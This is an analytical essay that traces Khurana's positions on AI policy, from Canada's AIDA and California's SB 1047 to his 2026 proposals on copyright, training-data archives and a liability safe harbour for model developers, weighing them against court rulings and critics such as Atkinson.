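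McCandlish still called computing power an important foundation of AI research and development, and Anthropic's spending supports this. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A company needs computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms and to serve its customers, and the size of a single training run reflects neither use.

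Khurana was therefore right that money would stop restricting access to good AI. His prediction that owning the most compute would stop helping a company to win has so far been wrong. WOMBO itself took investment in 2024 from the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Another of its backers told BetaKit that this gave the startup resources "which would not otherwise be available".

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

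Khurana wrote about regulation again in a Globe and Mail article that called Canada's AI rules "red tape". The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, reposted it with the date 2 January 2025. The article mentions the federal government's investment in the AI company Cohere, announced in December 2024, so the original can't have been published much earlier than the repost.

It was a critique of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government had introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. AIDA would have imposed rules on "high-impact" AI systems, with large penalties for breaking them. Khurana's main objection was that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not know which harms they had to avoid. He expected them to respond by adopting less AI. He thought this would be especially harmful because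 Canada had already fallen from third to 14th between 2017 and 2023 in a Stanford ranking of national AI strength.

The point about vagueness was fair about the original text, but by then the government had tried to fix the problem. In November 2023 the industry minister proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact systems, including those for hiring and health care. Khurana doesn't mention these amendments.

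He also criticised AIDA's lighter treatment of open models, which is surprising after the 2022 article. He argued that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do research and sell products at the same time, and that each activity supports the other. A law that spares research but restricts applications would therefore cut off the revenue and experience that make further research possible.

Khurana instead wanted something like SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. It covered only the largest "frontier" models. Khurana thought it dealt with harms "caused by AI itself" and left harmful uses to existing law on privacy and consumer protection. This was a change from 2018, when he had opposed almost any rule imposed in advance and had dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Now he cited Hinton's worries about catastrophe as a reason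 to regulate.

SB 1047 does not fit his distinction very well. The harms it named included mass casualties from weapons that someone used a model to build, which is misuse by a person. But it would also have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This is a prior restriction on the tool, of the kind he had rejected when Eshoo proposed it.

Eshoo opposed the bill and was one of eight California Democrats who wrote to Newsom about it, according to a further letter from the House Science Committee Democrats. The eight thought the bill focused on hypothetical extremes and neglected harms that were already visible, such as deepfakes. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice, a youth campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, and accused the eight of obstructing a state while Congress did nothing. Eshoo and Khurana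 appeared to have swapped sides because she had cared from the start about what people were doing with AI, while he was prepared to regulate in advance only for dangers he thought came from the technology itself.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Anthropic now partly agrees. According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, as in SB 1047, could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold one-tenth as high. A Canadian law like the one Khurana proposed would have faced the same problem within two years.

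AIDA lapsed without becoming law when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025. Khurana's side had wanted the bill to fail, but it lapsed because Justin Trudeau resigned, not because of a change of mind about AI. Civil society groups had also criticised the bill, but they wanted a stronger law. They objected that the bill exempted federal institutions and placed its commissioner inside the ministry responsible for promoting the industry. They wanted an independent regulator and proper public consultation.

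### Government as an early buyer

The exemption for federal institutions matters more because Khurana went on to argue that Canada's greatest opportunity in AI lay in government itself. He made this argument in *How the Federal Government Can Put AI on the Map*, published in the Ottawa Citizen on 7 May 2025, soon after Mark Carney won the federal election. Carney had named AI as one of five sectors at the centre of his industrial strategy, and Khurana thought Ottawa could help most as a customer. According to the article's subheading, the government has a history of being a "first-resort buyer" of new technology, which Khurana thought had spurred industry before.

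A large early order gives a young company revenue and a demanding user before private customers will take the risk. It also gives the government some influence over the product without a new law, because it can write conditions into the contract. Khurana began at free-market think tanks, so this is a fairly large role for the state by his standards, though he had already asked Washington to work closely with technology companies during the pandemic.

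Khurana argued that the government needed AI because service had not improved even though the number of federal public servants had grown by more than 40% since 2015 and spending by more than 58%. Complaints about waiting times at the Canada Revenue Agency, for example, rose 45% in 2023.

The staffing figure is striking even after accounting for population growth of about a sixth. The evidence on results is patchier. Khurana also cited hospital waits and school test scores, but the provinces run hospitals and schools, so the size of the federal workforce has little bearing on either. A service can also get worse for reasons that software won't fix, such as a complicated tax code.

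In March 2025, the government had already published an AI strategy for the federal public service, which Khurana's article mentions. The strategy provided for a central team of experts to help departments, training for staff, and more openness about where the government uses AI. It puts more emphasis on careful, public adoption by departments than on building up an industry. An older federal directive also requires departments to assess the likely effects of an automated decision system before using it. The government has good reason to impose this prior restriction on itself, because taxpayers can't go elsewhere the way a customer who dislikes a company's chatbot can.

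In October 2025 the auditor general reported that the revenue agency's chatbot, Charlie, had answered only two of six test questions correctly. Six questions are a small sample, and a newer model might well have done better, which Khurana could reasonably take as an argument for buying one. But the result also illustrates the risk that a government that buys early will get products before anyone knows how well they work. It would need people who can test them, and Khurana's figures on the growth of the public service don't show whether Ottawa had hired any.

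## TwelveLabs and the 2026 case for AI as a cultural medium

Sometime after July 2025, Khurana left MLSE for TwelveLabs, which had supplied MLSE's video search model. The Foundation for American Innovation calls him product lead at TwelveLabs, and a Realscreen page lists him as both "Lead, Agents and Applications" and "New Product Lead". These titles probably describe the same job.

TwelveLabs, founded in 2021, makes models that analyse existing footage. According to AI Engineer's *Video understanding AI*, a profile of the company, its Marengo model makes video searchable by picture, sound and speech. Pegasus turns footage into text, such as a list of scenes and what appears in them. Jockey, an agent still in research preview, answers questions about a whole collection by working in several steps, and refers to particular moments in its answers. The version of Marengo that TwelveLabs (2025)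 released in December 2025 handles 36 languages and videos up to four hours long. The company sells to media and advertising firms, governments, security agencies and carmakers.

Separately from this job, Khurana is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs fellowships and events and publishes policy work on subjects including innovation, governance and education. He has written for the foundation since 2020. On 13 August 2026 it published *The Medium Is the Hegemon*, his most ambitious argument so far.

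Khurana has a professional interest in the essay's proposals because he works for a video AI company. Looser copyright rules would help any company that trains video models, and a federal programme to digitise old film would create the kind of archive that TwelveLabs sells software to search. But he held some of these ideas before he joined TwelveLabs. His 2022 article on Stable Diffusion, written while he worked at WOMBO, argued that the law should pursue users and leave toolmakers alone.

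### A century of frontiers

Khurana argues that AI is a medium as well as a product, because it affects how people "make, see, and think". Each medium has what he calls a grammar, the conventions of form that creators everywhere end up copying. He thinks the country that supplies a medium's infrastructure sets its grammar, and that for a century this was the United States. He attributes this to the "frontier" that every new medium had, where newcomers could try things that established companies or the law would have blocked elsewhere.

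His first example is film. By 1908 Thomas Edison dominated the business from the East Coast and charged high fees for equipment, so ambitious filmmakers went to California, where they had more freedom from his patents. Khurana says that after the Second World War, 63% of globally distributed films were American.

In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court separated film production from cinema ownership, which Khurana thinks stopped the studios from taking over television too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resumed licensing new stations in 1952, and the number of stations rose from just over 100 to about 500 in four years. In 1970 the FCC stopped the networks from owning the programmes that filled their schedules, which made room for independent producers. Khurana writes that America was then exporting 150,000 hours of television a year, against 20,000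 for Britain, the next largest exporter.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) provided the opening for the internet. It generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress later added a copyright safe harbour for hosts that remove infringing material when the owner complains. Sites could therefore let people publish without checking everything first.

These examples involve two kinds of openness. The Paramount ruling and the FCC's 1970 rules each opened a market by restraining its largest companies, while Section 230 relieved companies of a burden. Khurana's proposals for AI mostly take the Section 230 approach. None of his proposals would stop a large developer from owning both the leading model and the products built on it, although his history of television is a good argument for such a rule.

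Khurana also mentions that Washington tied postwar aid for Europe to the distribution of American films, which gives the government a more direct part in Hollywood's success than it has in the frontier story. He calls *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) the first blockbuster but doesn't mention that the film glorified the Ku Klux Klan and helped revive it. This history would have supported his claim that film has political force, but it also shows that creative freedom can do harm.

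### TikTok and the Chinese models

In Khurana's history, TikTok's success was the first American defeat. YouTube had built its recommendations around search. TikTok instead used people's viewing behavior to choose the next video, so they didn't have to search. Its owner, ByteDance, spent an estimated $1 billion on advertising in 2018 as the app expanded abroad. Khurana argues that when Instagram and YouTube copied the format, they conceded that a geopolitical rival now defined the dominant medium.

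But TikTok doesn't fit the frontier theory well. As Khurana writes, China had kept American internet companies out while promoting its own. ByteDance developed its technology in that protected, closely supervised market, then expanded into open ones. If a company can create the world's dominant medium this way, domestic freedom is less necessary than the rest of the essay implies.

His main example of TikTok's diplomatic use is Nepal, which banned the app in 2023 and lifted the ban in 2024 when ByteDance agreed to follow local rules. Nepal signed an infrastructure agreement with China a few months later. In September 2025 it blocked Facebook, YouTube and other Western platforms, but not TikTok. TikTok had registered with the government as Nepal's rules required, and the blocked platforms had not. Viber, which belongs to a Japanese company, had also registered and stayed online, so the sequence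 is weaker evidence of diplomatic use than it looks. Khurana dates the fall of Nepal's government to February 2026 at the latest, but the prime minister resigned within a week of the block.

Khurana thinks the same thing is about to happen with generative AI. In his essay, he reports that Chinese models held half of the top ten places on video leaderboards, that more than 20,000 businesses used the Chinese video model Kling, and that OpenAI had shut down its video product, Sora. In March 2026, Chinese language models also overtook American ones on OpenRouter in tokens, the text fragments companies count to measure use.

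OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. Its figures exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, so they reflect the choices of price-conscious developers more than those of the public. Khurana attributes China's lead in video to its open-model strategy, but his two main examples, Kling and ByteDance's Seedance, are closed products. They show that Chinese companies make good video models, but not that open release wins users. His case is stronger for language models, where the best open model in December 2026 was Chinese.

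Whether a Chinese model carries Chinese culture also matters. In an April 2025 column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*, Tyler Cowen had argued that Chinese models also "think like Westerners", because their developers trained them largely on Western material and because DeepSeek, then the leading Chinese model, had probably learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. He expected them to differ mainly on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, such as Taiwan. On that view, America was winning the contest even when people used Chinese products.

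Cowen was writing about how language models reason, which doesn't settle how a video model will portray a family or a protest. Still, Khurana offers no example of a Chinese model pushing foreign creators towards Chinese values. He expects this to happen gradually, as models absorb the Chinese content rules they are trained under. That is possible, but much of the essay's urgency depends on this forecast.

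### Archives and copyright

Khurana's proposal to open America's cultural archives to AI developers follows most naturally from this. The Library of Congress holds 181 million items, most of them not yet digitised. Khurana wants federal institutions to provide everything in the public domain for AI training, with fast automated access, and to digitise everything from before 1928. He also wants a compulsory licence for works that are no longer on sale or whose owners cannot be found. This would let developers use those works on set terms without the owners' permission.

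Opening public-domain works takes nothing from copyright owners, and historians and filmmakers would benefit too. The 1928 cutoff is a little out of date, since American copyright on books and films published through 1930 had expired by January 2026. Chinese developers could presumably use the archive as well, which would spread American culture further if Cowen is right that training data carries culture, but would help Khurana's rivals if he is right that control of the model matters more.

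His copyright reforms are more contentious. American copyright originally lasted 14 years, renewable once. It now lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or generally 95 years from publication for corporate works. Khurana would cut this to life plus 50 years, or 50 years from publication for corporate works. A company that stopped making a work publicly available could no longer refuse to license it. He calls life plus 50 the "legal floor", which is correct under the main international copyright treaty, but the United States has promised life plus 70 in trade agreements with countries including Australia and South Korea.

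He would also exempt "all short-form content" to protect remixes and memes. He doesn't define the term, so it could cover whole songs. But he also wants a new, short-lived right in works made by AI, which American law doesn't protect unless a human contributed enough of the expression. His reason is that a studio is less likely to use AI if anyone may copy the result.

The most far-reaching of these proposals would exempt all AI training from copyright liability by declaring it "inherently transformative". Developers now rely mostly on fair use. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) explains that a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market. A use is transformative if it gives the material a new purpose or character. This helps the developer on the first factor but doesn't decide the case. Under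 Khurana's rule, courts would no longer weigh these factors for training, and copyright owners could sue only over what a model produces.

He is right that the law is uncertain. Two California judges found grounds for fair use in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, accepted Anthropic's training on books but not its building of a library of pirated copies, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). The other judge's ruling, in favour of Meta, was more cautious. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that both judges limited their rulings to the evidence before them. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the wider question was still open on 5 November 2026.

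On 29 September, six weeks after Khurana's essay appeared, the Third Circuit issued the first American appeals decision on AI training and fair use. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, and advertised it as an alternative to Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos that paired questions with good and bad answers. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly.

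This case is a good test of Khurana's rule. ROSS's product returned only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, so its outputs probably infringed nothing. Under a rule that judged only outputs, ROSS would probably have won, even though it had used Thomson Reuters' work to build a substitute for Thomson Reuters' product. Anyone who thinks that unfair should reject a blanket exemption. But the case also gives Khurana some support. ROSS closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Even if ROSS had won, the final answer on fair use would have come five years too late to save it.

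The ruling's reach is disputed. The court noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to test its reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, is pressing a similar case against OpenAI. It argues that training isn't transformative and that a market for training licences already exists, so developers who don't pay cause real losses. Khurana thinks private deals won't be enough, citing the collapse of one between Disney and OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as bad for fair use, so writers' organisations aren't united against Khurana.

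Atkinson has a more basic objection to a test based only on outputs. A person who reads a pirated book also learns from it, and is less likely than a model to reproduce it word for word. If training is lawful whenever the outputs don't infringe, people should be free to download any book they like as long as they don't publish copies. Congress could write a rule for machines alone, but it would have to explain why a company deserves more freedom than a reader. Alsup avoids most of this difficulty by ruling on the training and the piracy separately, and Khurana could adopt the same distinction without giving up much of his argument.

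### Liability for modified models

Khurana calls his last proposal "An AI Section 230". It would guarantee that developers are not liable for how others modify their models or build them into products. Illegal outputs would stay illegal, and the person who used the model would be responsible for them.

Suppose a company releases an open image model with a filter. A man downloads it, removes the filter, trains the model further on photographs of a neighbour and posts sexual images of her. He also gives the modified model to a website, which lets visitors make more.

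Under current federal law, the man commits a crime when he publishes the images, and a platform that carries them must remove them if she asks. The developer's position is less clear. She could sue it for negligence, arguing that it could foresee this misuse and released the model anyway. The developer would reply that the man changed the product and that the crime was his alone. Section 230 may not help the developer, because it covers material that someone else provides, and a model itself creates much of the picture.

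Under Khurana's proposal the man would be just as guilty, but her claim against the developer would fail at the start. If he was anonymous or had no money, she might get no compensation. It is less clear whether the website would be liable, and a statute would have to specify this. Khurana wants to enforce the law at the "deployment layer", which suggests that the site is liable for what it offers, but he also wants liability to attach "exclusively to the human actor who used the model", which suggests that only its visitors are.

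Safe harbours usually come with conditions. A host loses its protection from copyright liability if it ignores complaints, and even Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from federal criminal law. Khurana lists no conditions for model developers. Any useful condition would have to apply before release, because a developer asked to remove a model can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

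Atkinson, a law lecturer and former lawyer at Ai2, a non-profit developer of open models, would allow a far narrower exemption. It would cover only non-profits whose main purpose is research, that release their work for non-commercial use, and that give access only to verified researchers. Amazon and Moonshot would not meet the first condition. Limiting access to verified researchers would more or less end open models, since the public could no longer download them, and Atkinson accepts that open development might become prohibitively expensive. His legal analysis also leaves out tort law, which the neighbour in the example would rely on.

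His policy argument does apply to her case. Closed developers pay for testing and monitoring partly because a lawsuit or a scandal could hurt them. An unconditional safe harbour would take away much of that incentive from companies that can't fix a mistake after release. Khurana's best reply is that if fear of lawsuits keeps American companies from releasing open models, people who want one will download a Chinese model, and an American court will have little influence over its developer.

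### Precaution

In the essay, Khurana accepts that there are things users "should not be allowed to do with AI models", whatever their artistic purpose. But he objects that American companies treat the freedom of users as a risk to manage and restrict their models too heavily in advance. He compares this to Soviet cinema, which he thinks lost its creativity to theory and rules. The comparison isn't very close, because an artist whom one AI company refuses can try another, while a Soviet director couldn't go to a competing state. Khurana is more convincing when he also blames legal uncertainty, which affects all American developers at once.

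Khurana also objects to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He calls it an important pursuit and says American labs lead it, but he thinks the race has made them treat AI as a single tool with one end goal and neglect the cheap models that people around the world use for entertainment and self-expression. His objection doesn't address whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

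Some people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, fear that humans could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. They want developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, because nobody could correct a loss of control afterwards, and liability is little use if nobody can enforce it.

Atkinson's case for precaution applies even without superintelligence, because open models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Developers have to prevent every misuse, since an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally. When researchers find a flaw in a closed model, the company can fix it for all users at once, but the maker of an open model can't force anyone to install the fix. Atkinson also rejects the idea that open models keep America ahead, because China can download them too. That argument is weaker against Khurana,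 because he wants foreigners to use American models.

Khurana writes that Chinese models spread more easily because they lack guardrails, but an October 2026 announcement complicates this claim. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its new open model to limit misuse, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

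So at least one leading Chinese developer voluntarily restricts its open models. The restriction is modest, since the new model still scores more than twice as high on this test as the old one. Hacking is also very different from the creative uses that concern Khurana, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Moonshot has become stricter with artists. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker could use that one instead. This supports Khurana's view that restraint by one company achieves little when a competitor doesn't follow.

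But Moonshot's method also addresses a practical objection to putting conditions on a safe harbour. Users can remove a filter in minutes, but they need data and further training to restore knowledge that a model never learned. A law could protect developers who take steps like this before release and leave others open to lawsuits.

Only 19 months earlier, Khurana had taken a stricter position, recommending a Canadian law modelled on SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on the largest AI models. The 2026 essay doesn't mention that bill. The essay's safe harbour would cover AI models in general, including those SB 1047 would have covered, and would protect a developer even if someone modified its model to help build a weapon. Khurana could make the two positions compatible by excluding the most capable models from the safe harbour, but he doesn't propose this.
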